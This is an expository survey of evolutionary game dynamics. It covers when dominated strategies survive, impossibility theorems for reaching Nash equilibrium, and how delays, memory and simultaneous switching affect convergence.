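Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem is that for every dynamic satisfying four conditions, there is a game in which, from most starting states, the share of agents using a strictly dominated strategy never falls below some positive level. Two of the conditions are positive correlation and Nash stationarity. The third is continuity, which requires small changes in payoffs or shares to have small effects on the motion. The fourth is *innovation*, which requires some agents to start using an unused strategy if it is a best response and the population is not at a Nash equilibrium.

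The proof adds a copy of the third strategy, called Twin, to the hypnodisk game. Play still ends up circling in a region without equilibria. A circuit without Twin would pass through states where the third strategy is a best response. Twin would be equally good there, so by innovation some agents would adopt it. Twin therefore keeps a positive share of the population, even if its payoff is reduced by a sufficiently small amount.

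The theorem does not establish how large the handicap can be, and for some protocols it may have to be tiny. Only computations for particular protocols show the size of the effect.

Dominated strategies survive because agents compare current payoffs, which never settle. A strategy that is always second best can still be better than what many agents are currently using. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that even simple agents would avoid a strategy they know to be dominated. To know this, however, an agent must compare two strategies at every population state, and in a game with many strategies agents may see only a few payoffs at a time. Their result is therefore more plausible for drivers with hundreds of routes than for players of a four-strategy game who can see the whole payoff table.

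### Why elimination under imitation is fragile

The replicator dynamic eliminates Twin in all these games, because the ratio of Twin users to Scissors users falls at a percentage rate equal to the handicap. If the handicap is zero, the ratio stays constant, so a population that starts with three Scissors players for every Twin player keeps that ratio. Even a slight change in the protocol can then determine what happens to the two shares.

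Hofbauer and Sandholm let agents put weight 0.9 on pairwise imitation and 0.1 on Smith's pairwise comparison rule, in a game where a win has payoff 1 and a loss −1.1. With an exact twin of Scissors, almost every path leads to a limit cycle with equal shares of Scissors and Twin. With a feeble twin, the cycle shifts a little and the dominated strategy survives. When Twin is rare, the few agents who find it by looking through the list of strategies increase its share by a large percentage, which makes up for its lower payoff. The small weight on pairwise comparison that lets imitators escape false equilibria also protects dominated strategies in a game that cycles.

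Pure imitation does not always eliminate dominated strategies either. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat still let agents adopt only strategies they have seen others use, but change how agents choose whom to copy. In one of their examples, a revising agent who meets someone with the same strategy tries once more. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the shares of two strategies, a user of strategy 1 then considers strategy 2 with probability $x_2(1+x_1)$ instead of $x_2$. Users of the more common strategy try again more often, so the change raises their chance of considering a switch by a larger factor than it does for users of the rarer one.

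Suppose that strategy 1 always pays 1, strategy 2 always pays 0.8, and agents copy the person they meet at a rate equal to that person's payoff. The flows in the two directions balance when

$$0.8\,(1+x_1) = 1 + x_2,$$

that is, when one third of the population uses the dominated strategy. If agents tried only once, it would die out. With a second try, it survives as long as it pays more than half as much as the other.

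These agents never compare payoffs, so some of them switch to the worse strategy even when the shares have stopped changing. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies also survive when agents copy only people who earn more than they do, provided the way they meet others favours rare strategies or common ones. In a two-strategy game such agents would never join the dominated strategy, so the proof again uses the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin. In suitable versions of this game, the dominated strategy keeps a share of almost one half if the rule favours rare strategies, and it can keep almost the whole population if the rule favours common ones and the dominated strategy starts out more common than its twin.

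Ordinary imitation can also fail to eliminate a strategy that is worse than a mix of two others at every state but not worse than either one alone at every state. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, show that such strategies die out if the dynamic is *convex monotonic*. This means that whenever a mix pays more than a strategy, the average percentage growth rate of the strategies in the mix, weighted by their shares in it, must exceed that strategy's growth rate. If percentage growth rates depend only on current payoffs and violate this condition, there are games in which a dominated strategy survives from many starting states. The dissatisfied imitators who abandon a strategy at the rate $e^{-F_i}$ violate it because they react more strongly to a loss than to an equally large gain. As a result, a mix of one very good and one very bad strategy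 can have a higher average payoff than a mediocre strategy but also a higher average rate of abandonment.

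## Whether any revision protocol can reach equilibrium in every game

No continuous dynamic that satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in the hypnodisk game. Agents might still reach equilibrium with some other kind of rule, perhaps one that sometimes leads them towards lower payoffs. If there are no restrictions on the rule, the state can follow $\dot x = x^* - x$ for some equilibrium $x^*$, which leads straight to $x^*$ in any game. But agents could follow this rule only if they knew $x^*$, which depends on everyone's payoffs in a game between several populations. The difficulty is to find a rule that works in every game using only information agents could plausibly have.

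### Uncoupled dynamics

A dynamic is *uncoupled* if no population's adjustment depends on the payoff functions of the others:

$$\dot x^i = F^i(x;\, u^i) \quad \text{for every population } i.$$

Here $x$ is the state of all the populations together, $x^i$ is the list of shares in population $i$, and $u^i$ is that population's payoff function. The five standard protocols are all uncoupled. The definition also allows much more sophisticated agents, who observe the shares in every population, know their own payoffs at every state and respond in any way.

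Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, even in games that have only one. One of their two proofs uses Mismatching Pennies, where the only equilibrium is an even split in all three populations. This equilibrium changes if population 3, which wants to differ from population 1, earns 1.5 instead of 1 for playing Heads against Tails. When a share $p$ of population 1 plays Heads, population 3 then earns $1.5(1-p)$ from Heads and $p$ from Tails, which are equal at $p = 0.6$. The new equilibrium is therefore (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), so population 1 has to play differently even though only population 3's payoffs changed.

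A dynamic that reaches equilibrium in both games must leave population 1 at rest at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) in the new game. Uncoupled agents in population 1 can't tell the two games apart, so they must also be at rest at that state in the original game. The same argument works for any other value of $p$ in place of 0.6. In the original game, population 1 therefore does not move back to an even split while the other two populations are evenly split, and the same holds for populations 2 and 3.

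This is enough to make the equilibrium unstable. Small deviations from a rest point grow or shrink at rates given by the real parts of the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives $\partial \dot x^i/\partial x^j$. The diagonal entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts. Under the replicator dynamic they are $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14 \pm 0.43i$. A deviation that is the same in all three populations dies out at rate 1/2, and any other deviation spirals outwards at rate 1/4.

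The theorem covers deterministic, continuously differentiable dynamics that depend only on the current shares. Hart and Mas-Colell also require small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially, so the theorem doesn't exclude a rule that converges more slowly. Best response falls outside the theorem because its direction jumps, but it still cycles in Mismatching Pennies. No uncoupled dynamic of the kind covered converges exponentially to equilibrium in every game whose payoffs lie within a given distance of Mismatching Pennies, however small that distance.

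Uncoupled dynamics do converge in zero-sum games and potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that knowing a game belongs to such a class already gives a player information about the others' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, one player's payoffs determine the other's. The theorem also doesn't apply within a single population, where everyone has the same payoff function and so knows everyone else's. A rule that moves straight toward $x^*$ counts as uncoupled there, but it is just as implausible, because each agent would have to solve the game first.

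Play can also move away from a strict equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc, and each wants to be as close as possible to a target that, near the centre, is twice as far out as the other player's point. The only equilibrium has both players at the centre, and it is strict. Uncoupledness forces each player towards their target, so when both are slightly off centre in the same direction, each draws the other further out. By contrast, for games with finitely many strategies, *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) cites several proofs that, under certain classes of learning rules, an equilibrium attracts all nearby play if and only if it is strict.

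Agents are by definition in equilibrium when each is playing its best strategy given what the others are currently playing. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled agents know their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, so each can find its best strategy, but that this information isn't enough to get them to equilibrium if they start elsewhere.

### A ring of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the requirement of uncoupledness. They allow any deterministic rule under which the next state depends continuously on the current one, however much the agents know about each other. They require Nash equilibria to be rest points, but other states may be rest points too. They prove that for some games no such rule converges to the set of equilibria, in a strict sense of "converges".

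That sense comes from Charles Conley's 1970s work on dynamical systems. A state is *chain recurrent* if the population can return to it by following the dynamic with a few small jumps along the way, however small we require the jumps to be. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, compares the jumps to a computation's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to convince us that we are on a cycle. Rest points and limit cycles are chain recurrent. Under the replicator dynamic, only the three rest points are chain recurrent in Coordination, whereas every state is in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. Conley proved that every dynamic has a Lyapunov function that falls along all paths outside the chain recurrent set, so a population always ends up in that set. If the set consists exactly of the Nash equilibria, they fully describe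 the population's long-run behavior.

The counterexample is a game by Kohlberg and Mertens for two players with three strategies each. Both have the same payoffs, with a row for each of the player's own strategies and a column for each of the opponent's:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both players using strategy 1, written (1, 1), is an equilibrium. From there, player 2 can switch to strategy 3 without lowering their payoff, and the result, (1, 3), is also an equilibrium. Further switches of this kind lead to (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1). The mixtures between each pair of consecutive equilibria are also equilibria, and there are no others. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided ring in a four-dimensional state space.

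Suppose some dynamic converged to this ring, with a Lyapunov function that is constant on the ring and falls everywhere else. Because the state space has no holes, we can stretch a sheet across the ring. Let every point of the sheet follow the dynamic. The edge stays put because it consists of equilibria, and after some finite time the rest of the sheet lies in a thin tube around the ring. But the tube does not extend across the middle of the ring, so the sheet would have to tear to fit inside it, and a continuous dynamic cannot tear a sheet.

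The *Conley index* expresses this argument algebraically. For an attractor, it records the holes in any region around the attractor that the dynamic carries into itself. All such regions for the same attractor have the same holes. The tube has one hole and the whole state space has none, so the ring can't attract the whole space.

The theorem still allows every path to reach an equilibrium, although the abstract of the 2022 version describes it as showing that some paths must not. Suppose every state moves straight towards one equilibrium $y$ on the ring, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by switching to best responses. The speed is zero only at equilibria, so every path ends at one. But a population resting at another equilibrium $z$ may need only a tiny push towards $y$ to travel all the way there, through states that are not equilibria. Further tiny pushes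 can then move it along the ring back to $z$, because each stop on the way is a rest point. A finite population always fluctuates a little, so it could repeat this trip indefinitely. The theorem therefore excludes convergence that withstands small disturbances, which is the kind that matters for a real population.

Few games have a ring of exact equilibria, and the ring breaks up when the payoffs change slightly. Milionis and colleagues therefore also consider approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the set of approximate equilibria in this game has a hole when $\varepsilon$ is 0.09, but the hole closes before $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.12. Games with nearly the same payoffs also have such a hole, so the failure is not limited to this game. However, the proof assumes that the population rests at every approximate equilibrium,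 which is false if agents keep improving until they reach an exact equilibrium.

The rule that heads for a chosen equilibrium $y$ reaches equilibrium in almost all games. Milionis and colleagues show that it converges even in their strict sense if the game is non-degenerate, which rules out rings of equilibria. But the rule requires finding $y$ first, a problem that is complete for the complexity class PPAD and has no known efficient algorithm. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that any such dynamic is equally hard to find. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that dynamics which are easy to compute locally and have certain further properties can't reach equilibrium in all games unless complexity classes collapse. Simple agents may therefore be unable to reach equilibrium even where topology permits it.

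### Agents who remember or forecast payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof depends on the state being nothing more than the current shares. Under a *higher-order* dynamic, agents also keep a record $z$ of past payoffs. In the simplest version, which Arslan and Shamma studied, they respond to

$$p + \gamma\lambda(p - z), \qquad \dot z = \lambda(p - z),$$

instead of the current payoffs $p$. The record $z$ lags behind $p$, so $\lambda(p - z)$ estimates how fast payoffs are changing, and the whole expression is a forecast of payoffs $\gamma$ units of time ahead. The rule is still uncoupled, since agents see only their own payoffs.

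In Mismatching Pennies, a forecast of this kind is enough to stabilize the equilibrium. Suppose that agents follow the replicator dynamic but respond to payoffs forecast two units of time ahead, and that their record follows payoffs closely. Deviations that grew at rate 1/4 without the forecast now shrink at rate 1/4. Forecasts of less than one unit are too weak to stop the spiral, and with forecasts of more than four units agents overreact. (Here agents do the forecasting, although the environment can also supply payoffs that anticipate change.)

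Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that for any finite game with a completely mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition, some higher-order version of the replicator dynamic makes the equilibrium attract nearby paths. The same dynamic also works for games with slightly different payoffs. They extend the result to players who see only the payoff of the strategy they just used.

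But the right rule depends on the game. With forecasts two units ahead, the equilibrium of Mismatching Pennies becomes unstable again if one population's payoffs are more than eight times as large as before, or less than an eighth as large, even though this rescaling changes nobody's incentives. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study a class of higher-order rules based on gradient play, in which players shift their mix in the direction of higher payoffs. They prove that for any linear rule in this class that stabilizes the equilibrium of Mismatching Pennies, multiplying one player's payoffs by some factor makes it unstable again. Their 2025 paper constructs pairs of games such that no higher-order rule satisfying mild conditions can reach the mixed equilibria of both.

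These rules need little information while they run, but someone must choose their parameters to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma don't explain how agents could find suitable parameters without knowing the others' payoffs. Their convergence results are also local, so they guarantee convergence only when play starts near equilibrium.

No sensible rule with memory can reach certain equilibria, such as the two-thirds split in Coordination. Toonsi and Shamma show that higher-order gradient play can stabilize the mixed equilibrium of a two-player coordination game, but only if the players' internal records are unstable. Such a player may never settle on the best strategy even when payoffs never change, so it is hard to see why anyone would adopt such a rule.

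Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, prove a similar limit for single populations. Their rule is the replicator dynamic with a filtered payoff signal added to each strategy's total of past payoffs. The filter has to be stable, meaning that its memory of old payoffs fades. Let $g(s)$ describe how strongly it responds to payoffs that grow at rate $s$. If the ordinary replicator dynamic has a deviation that grows steadily at a rate $\kappa > 0$, the new dynamic has one that grows at any rate $s > 0$ satisfying

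$$\kappa\left(\frac1s + g(s)\right) = 1.$$

The left side is very large when $s$ is near zero and approaches zero as $s$ grows, so it equals 1 somewhere in between. Some deviation therefore keeps growing, whatever the filter. At the two-thirds split in Coordination, $\kappa$ is 2/3, so no filter of this kind can stabilize that split.

In contractive games, some filters stabilize equilibria and others destabilize them. Abdelraouf and colleagues had already shown that a strictly *passive* filter makes an isolated mixed equilibrium attract nearby play in any contractive game. A filter is passive if, when payoffs oscillate, its output never opposes them on average over a cycle. The later paper proves that, conversely, every filter that is not passive makes the equilibrium of some strictly contractive game unstable. One example is a filter that smooths payoffs twice and so responds late. In a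 version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where a win pays 2.74, a loss −2.59 and a tie −0.15, ordinary replicator agents spiral in to the equal split, but agents who add the filter's late signal spiral away from it.

Agents can also let old payoffs fade from the totals. With enough fading or enough noise, every game with smooth payoffs has a rest point that attracts nearby paths, but it is a logit equilibrium and usually not a Nash equilibrium. At this point, no agent can gain more than $\eta \ln n$ by switching, where $n$ is the number of strategies and $\eta$ is the noise level. For three strategies and a noise level of 0.2, that bound is 0.22. Less noise brings the rest point closer to Nash equilibrium but may make it unstable.

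### Random search

Neither impossibility theorem applies to rules with randomness. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2004) shows that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they sometimes move at random and remember a little of past play. In games that have a pure equilibrium, where each player uses a single strategy, remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to converge to such an equilibrium with probability 1. For example, a player can repeat a strategy if no one changed strategy between those rounds and the player's own choice was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. The random choices eventually bring all the players to a pure equilibrium for two rounds in a row, and after that they stay there.

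Reaching equilibrium may take a very long time. If ten players with two strategies each all choose at random, the probability that they land on a particular equilibrium twice in a row is about one in a million. Milionis and colleagues note that a crude search, in which the state repeatedly jumps to a random point, eventually comes as close to an equilibrium as we like, but only after a time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. Foster and Young found uncoupled rules that keep play close to equilibrium most of the time, but play repeatedly moves away from it.

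Random search helps large populations even less, because the independent experiments of thousands of agents average out into the mean dynamic. It could work only if the agents coordinated their experiments so that the whole population moved at once, which independent commuters have no way to do.

### Aiming for something weaker than Nash equilibrium

Uncoupled players can reliably reach a *correlated equilibrium*. Imagine that a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution $q$ and tells each player privately which strategy to use. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying, that is, if for every player $i$ and every pair of strategies $j$ and $k$

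$$\sum_{s:\, s_i = j} q(s)\,\big[u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\big] \le 0.$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ would have gained at the combination $s$ by using $k$ instead of $j$. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently.

Players can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If $q$ records how often each combination occurred in actual play, the left side measures player $i$'s regret at not having used $k$ whenever he used $j$. When all these regrets vanish, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium. Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) found uncoupled rules that achieve this in every game. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, a player switches from $j$ to $k$ with probability proportional to this regret.

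In Mismatching Pennies, suppose the three players spend equal time at each of the six combinations in which they do not all choose the same side. When a player uses one side, the next player is using the other two thirds of the time, so switching would lower the player's average payoff. This distribution of play is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and each player earns 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be coordination in either the players' rules or the equilibrium concept.

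Players who follow such rules need to know what their other strategies would have paid, but nothing about anyone else's payoffs. The result predicts only long-run frequencies, and play may keep cycling from day to day. Many simpler rules, including the replicator dynamic, guarantee only that players wouldn't have done better by using one fixed strategy throughout. Average play then approaches the larger set of *coarse* correlated equilibria. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, note that in some two-player games a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where average play under these rules approaches Nash equilibrium.

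In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed a different replacement, which uses the chain recurrent set as the prediction. By Conley's theorem, every deterministic dynamic converges to this set. But the set depends on the dynamic as well as the game, so we need to know how agents revise before we can predict anything. The prediction may also be uninformative. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamic, the set includes every state. If the gain from a win is even slightly larger than the loss from a defeat, the set shrinks abruptly to the equal split and the edges of the state space. Because of this fragility, Milionis and colleagues recommend a coarser description, the *Morse decomposition*, which groups states into a few regions that survive small changes in the equations and records which regions lead to which.

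## Delays, unequal revision rates and simultaneous switching

The convergence theorems so far assume that payoffs change as soon as agents switch, that all agents reconsider equally often, and that they do so one at a time. Real populations violate all three assumptions. Drivers act on last week's travel times, firms that buy cheap machine parts have to reorder sooner than firms that buy durable ones, and many companies revise their plans in the same week of the year. Some of the theorems still hold without these assumptions, but others fail, even in games as simple as Hawk-Dove.

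### Payoffs that lag behind

In Hawk-Dove, all five standard protocols lead to half Hawks and half Doves from any mixed start. Suppose that agents follow the Smith rule but respond to the payoffs of $\tau$ time units ago. When the Hawk share is $y$ above one half, Hawks earn $2y$ less than Doves. About half the population uses Hawk and leaves it at that rate, so the Hawk share falls at a rate of about $y$. With the delay,

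$$\dot y(t) = -y(t-\tau).$$

If the delay is short, the population overshoots the equilibrium a little and then settles. Once $\tau$ exceeds $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), the swings grow, because agents keep leaving Hawk long after it has become the better choice.

A gradual lag can do less harm. Suppose that agents respond to a running average $q$ of payoffs, such as a traffic app might show, which follows the true payoffs according to

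$$\dot q_i = \lambda\,(F_i(x) - q_i).$$

The information in this running average has a mean age of $1/\lambda$ time units. In Hawk-Dove, the Smith dynamic still returns to equilibrium for every positive $\lambda$. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 2 and a loss of 1, Smith agents spiral in to the equal split when there is no lag. With the running average, the equal split becomes unstable if the mean age exceeds 0.074 time units, which is about 3% of the time the population takes for one circuit. Both games are strictly contractive, so strict contractiveness alone doesn't determine whether the population still converges with a lag.

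### Two connected systems

Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, treat the population and the source of its payoffs as two systems in a feedback loop. The population's state changes in response to payoffs, and the payoff mechanism determines payoffs from that state. The mechanism may have a memory, such as the running average $q$. An ordinary population game is a mechanism without memory. According to *From Population Games to Payoff Dynamics Models*, mechanisms with memory can represent, at least approximately, inertia and delays that ordinary games cannot. Park and colleagues require only that the payoffs settle at those of some fixed game, the *stationary game*, if the population stops moving. In the Hawk-Dove example with the running average, the stationary game is Hawk-Dove itself.

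With memory, the same population state can come with different payoffs, so the earlier proofs, which use a Lyapunov function of the state alone, no longer work. One could look for a function of both the state and the memory, but would need a new one for each pairing of a protocol and a mechanism. Passivity, a concept from control theory, lets one analyze the protocol and the mechanism separately.

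For the Smith rule, take the Lyapunov function that measures the gains available to agents, but let the payoffs $p$ come from anywhere:

$$S(x,p) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} x_i\,[p_j - p_i]_+^2.$$

Its rate of change along any path is

$$\dot S = \tfrac12\sum_i \dot x_i \sum_j [p_j - p_i]_+^2 \;+\; \sum_i \dot p_i\,\dot x_i.$$

The first sum is never positive, because agents move from strategies with more room for improvement to strategies with less. If payoffs stayed fixed, agents would use up their opportunities to improve. The last sum is positive when payoffs rise for the strategies that are gaining users, and only this can create new opportunities. A protocol is *δ-passive* if it has a *storage function*, which is a function like $S$ that is never negative, is zero only where the population would rest, and grows no faster than $\sum_i \dot p_i \dot x_i$.

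The payoff mechanism has to satisfy a matching condition, *δ-antipassivity*, which requires that the total of $\sum_i \dot p_i \dot x_i$ over time never exceed a limit set by the mechanism's initial state, whatever the population does. The mechanism can therefore supply only a finite amount of new opportunity to the population. Contractive games without memory meet this condition with a limit of zero, because their $\sum_i \dot p_i \dot x_i$ is never positive. A mechanism with memory has its own storage function, which measures how much opportunity it can still supply. The sum of this function and the population's storage function never rises, so the sum can serve as the Lyapunov function for the whole loop.

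Park and colleagues prove that the population reaches the Nash equilibria of the stationary game if the protocol is δ-passive and satisfies Nash stationarity, and the mechanism is δ-antipassive. Integrable excess payoff protocols such as BNN and impartial pairwise comparison protocols such as Smith's qualify. A running average of payoffs qualifies if the stationary game has a strictly concave potential, as Hawk-Dove does. It never qualifies in Rock-Paper-Scissors, because a population that cycled fast enough could get new opportunities to gain by switching on every cycle. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee there, although the Smith dynamic still converges locally if the average gives enough weight to recent payoffs. Arcak and Martins (2020), in *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games*, also check the protocols and the mechanism separately, for several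 interacting populations.

For logit agents, the storage function falls faster than δ-passivity requires, by at least $2\eta\sum_i \dot x_i^2$ at noise level $\eta$. Park and colleagues show that this surplus can offset a shortfall of the same size or smaller in the payoff mechanism. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 1 and a loss of 2, the shortfall is $\tfrac12\sum_i \dot x_i^2$, so logit agents with a noise level above 0.25 reach the equal split from every start. A noise level above 0.17 is enough for the equal split to attract nearby paths. Excess payoff and pairwise comparison protocols never have such a surplus.

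### Imitators and anticipatory payoffs

The replicator dynamic is not δ-passive, because imitators respond slowly to a payoff gap when a strategy is rare and quickly when it is common. Suppose that two strategies have equal payoffs, 1% of agents use strategy 1, and its payoff then rises by 1. Few agents switch at first. When half the population uses strategy 1, the gap closes again. Opening and closing the gap contributes about $0.005 - 0.125 = -0.12$ to the total of $\sum_i \dot p_i \dot x_i$ over time. A gap of 0.1 in favour of strategy 2 can then slowly return the population to its starting state, adding only about 0.001. Repeating this cycle lowers the total without limit. A storage function would have to fall at least as far, which is impossible because it can't be negative.

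Imitators satisfy a different condition, passivity with respect to payoffs themselves instead of their rates of change. Under the replicator dynamic, the distance $H$ between the population and a fixed mix $x^*$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\,p_i$ for any payoffs. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025) use a condition of this kind to obtain the finite regret that their convergence result relies on. They also show that some protocols with added memory keep finite regret and converge in contractive games where the original protocols fail to converge.

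Counterclockwise dissipativity, the condition behind the earlier convergence results for payoffs that depend on the past, restricts the payoff mechanism more and the protocol less. Martins, Certório and Hankins (2024), in *Counterclockwise Dissipativity, Potential Games and Evolutionary Nash Equilibrium Learning*, study this condition, which amounts to a limit on

$$\int_0^T \sum_i p_i\,\dot x_i\,dt,$$

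the total gain that agents can collect by switching, valued at the payoffs of the moment. If the protocol has positive correlation, agents collect something whenever the population moves. Since the total can't exceed the limit, the movement has to die down, and with Nash stationarity it can do so only at equilibria of the stationary game. In an ordinary potential game the integral is the rise in the potential, so it has a limit. In Rock-Paper-Scissors agents can circle and collect gains forever.

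A running average of payoffs fails this test even in Hawk-Dove. The average keeps showing a high payoff for a strategy after agents have crowded into it, so a population that moved back and forth could collect apparent gains on every trip. Payoffs that anticipate change do pass the test. Jeng and Martins consider

$$p = F(x) + k\,\big(F(x) - F(q)\big), \qquad \dot q = \lambda(x - q),$$

where $q$ is now a running average of the population state. When the state changes slowly, $p$ is roughly the payoff that $F$ will give $k/\lambda$ time units from now. In their road network, the extra term works as a toll on routes where congestion is growing and as a bonus on routes where it is falling. The toll vanishes when traffic is steady, so it doesn't change the equilibrium.

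Drivers choose among three routes, which take $5 + 6(x_1 + x_3)$, $4 + 16x_2^2$ and $4 + 6x_1 + 10x_3$ units of time, where $x_i$ is the share of drivers on route $i$. At the only equilibrium, a quarter of drivers use the first route, half use the second and a quarter use the third, and every trip takes 8 units. One simulation starts with everyone on the second route, which then takes 20 units, while the others would take 5 and 4. BNN drivers, Smith drivers and near-imitators who give pairwise comparison a weight of only 0.01 all reach the equilibrium. If the running average is correct at the start, the potential never falls below its starting value on the way to equilibrium.

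Their results also cover some games with several equilibria. The part of the payoff that the toll anticipates must have a strictly concave potential, but the potential of the whole game may have several peaks. The population then reaches the set of equilibria from every start. If there are finitely many equilibria, the stable ones are exactly those at local peaks of the potential. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025) applies the same condition to agents who choose in a hierarchy, for instance between train and car before choosing a route. Its guarantee is weaker for payoffs with memory than for immediate payoffs.

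### When users of some strategies reconsider more often

In Kara and Martins's machine-parts example, a part's payoff is the negative of its total cost, which is its price plus its failure rate times the cost of replacing it. The price rises with demand. Firms choose again only when a part fails, so those with unreliable parts choose more often. A labour market can work the same way: employers who offer cheap contracts lose staff sooner, so they choose again sooner.

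If users of strategy $i$ reconsider at rate $\lambda_i$, all their switch rates are multiplied by $\lambda_i$. This doesn't move the equilibria if agents only switch to better-paid strategies, because at a Nash equilibrium no strategy pays better than the ones in use. Unequal rates can move the equilibrium if agents make mistakes. Suppose that two parts have equal payoffs, one fails twice as often, and firms choose replacements by logit. Each part then gets half of all orders, but the durable part is in two thirds of the machines because it lasts twice as long.

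In potential games, pairwise comparison converges at any positive revision rates, because every switch raises the potential no matter how often switches happen. Convergence is harder to prove in contractive games, because with unequal rates the natural storage function weights each strategy's squared gains by its revision rate, and it can rise when an agent switches to a better strategy. For example, if three strategies have payoffs 0, 0.1 and 1, the squared gains available sum to 1.01 for a user of the worst strategy and 0.81 for a user of the middle one. If users of the middle strategy revise twice as often as users of the worst, the weighted sums are 1.01 and 1.62, so an agent who moves from the worst strategy to the middle one raises the storage function.

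Pairwise comparison with such rates is no longer impartial, so the earlier guarantee for contractive games does not apply. Kara and Martins derive conditions on the revision rates under which the population still reaches equilibrium, both in contractive games and in a wider class where the inequality holds only after weighting the populations, as in the market for machine parts. The result also holds for suitable payoffs with memory.

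### Revisions that take several stages

A random alarm clock is memoryless, so an agent who has waited a long time is no more likely to reconsider in the next minute than one who has just reconsidered. This describes drivers poorly, because they have to finish one trip before choosing the next route. Studies of traffic often find that travel times fit an *Erlang* distribution, the distribution of a sum of several independent random waiting times. If the time between revisions is the sum of four such waiting times with equal means, its standard deviation is half its mean, whereas with the random alarm clock the two are equal.

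*Population Games With Erlang Clocks* keeps track of the stage each agent has reached. If $x_{i,l}$ is the share of agents using strategy $i$ who are in stage $l$ of $m$, agents pass from one stage to the next at rate $\lambda$, and only those in the last stage can revise:

$$\dot x_{i,l} = \lambda\,(x_{i,l-1} - x_{i,l}) \quad (l \ge 2), \qquad \dot x_{i,1} = \sum_j x_{j,m}\,\rho_{ji} - \lambda x_{i,1}.$$

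(Here $\rho_{ii}$ is the rate at which agents reconsider and keep strategy $i$.)

Under pairwise comparison, convergence holds in every potential game. The potential rises at the rate $\sum_{i,j} x_{i,m}\,\rho_{ij}(F_j - F_i)$, which is never negative. This rate can be zero away from equilibrium if everyone in the last stage already uses a best strategy. Agents with worse strategies are then still in earlier stages, and the potential rises again when they reach the last one.

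For contractive games, the paper's analysis requires a further condition and involves agents' highest switching rate and how strongly contractive the game is. Under the Smith rule, the stages hardly matter near an equilibrium with all strategies in use, because each strategy's users are spread almost evenly over them. The equilibrium of good Rock-Paper-Scissors therefore stays locally stable with any number of stages. Convergence could fail only far from equilibrium, where the users of one strategy may nearly all be in the same stage.

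### Everyone switches at once

If many agents reconsider at the same moment, they all act on payoffs that their own switches are about to change. Suppose that in Hawk-Dove a share $h$ of the population reconsiders each morning and chooses the strategy that paid best the day before. This share is the *step size*. When Hawks are below one half, the Hawk share goes from $x$ to $(1-h)x + h$, and when they are above one half it goes to $(1-h)x$. From almost any start, the population ends up alternating between

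$$\frac{1-h}{2-h} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2-h}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the Hawk share alternates between 47.4% and 52.6%. With 0.3 it alternates between 41% and 59%, and with 1 the whole population switches back and forth between Dove and Hawk. As the step size goes to zero, both values approach one half, so the mean dynamic describes the population well when few agents reconsider at once.

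Protocols that respond to the size of the payoff difference cause less overshooting, because agents switch less often near the equilibrium. If all agents revise each morning by the Smith rule, a Hawk share of 20% becomes 68%, then 44%, 51% and 50%. If they revise by pairwise imitation, with the response multiplied by $s$, the Hawk share follows

$$x' = x + s\,x(1-x)(1-2x).$$

Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the deviation from one half by $1 - s/2$. At $s = 1$, the original protocol, the deviation halves every morning. For $s$ between 2 and 4 the population overshoots but still converges. Above 4 it moves away from the equilibrium, and at $s = 5$ it alternates between 28% and 72%.

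At $s = 8$ the motion is chaotic. If we write the Hawk share as $x = \tfrac12(1+\cos\theta)$, the angle $\theta$ triples at every step, and so does any small error in it. A Hawk share that starts at 20% moves to 97%, 74%, 0.2%, 2%, 17% and then 92%. If it starts at 20.1% instead, it is at 14% after six steps.

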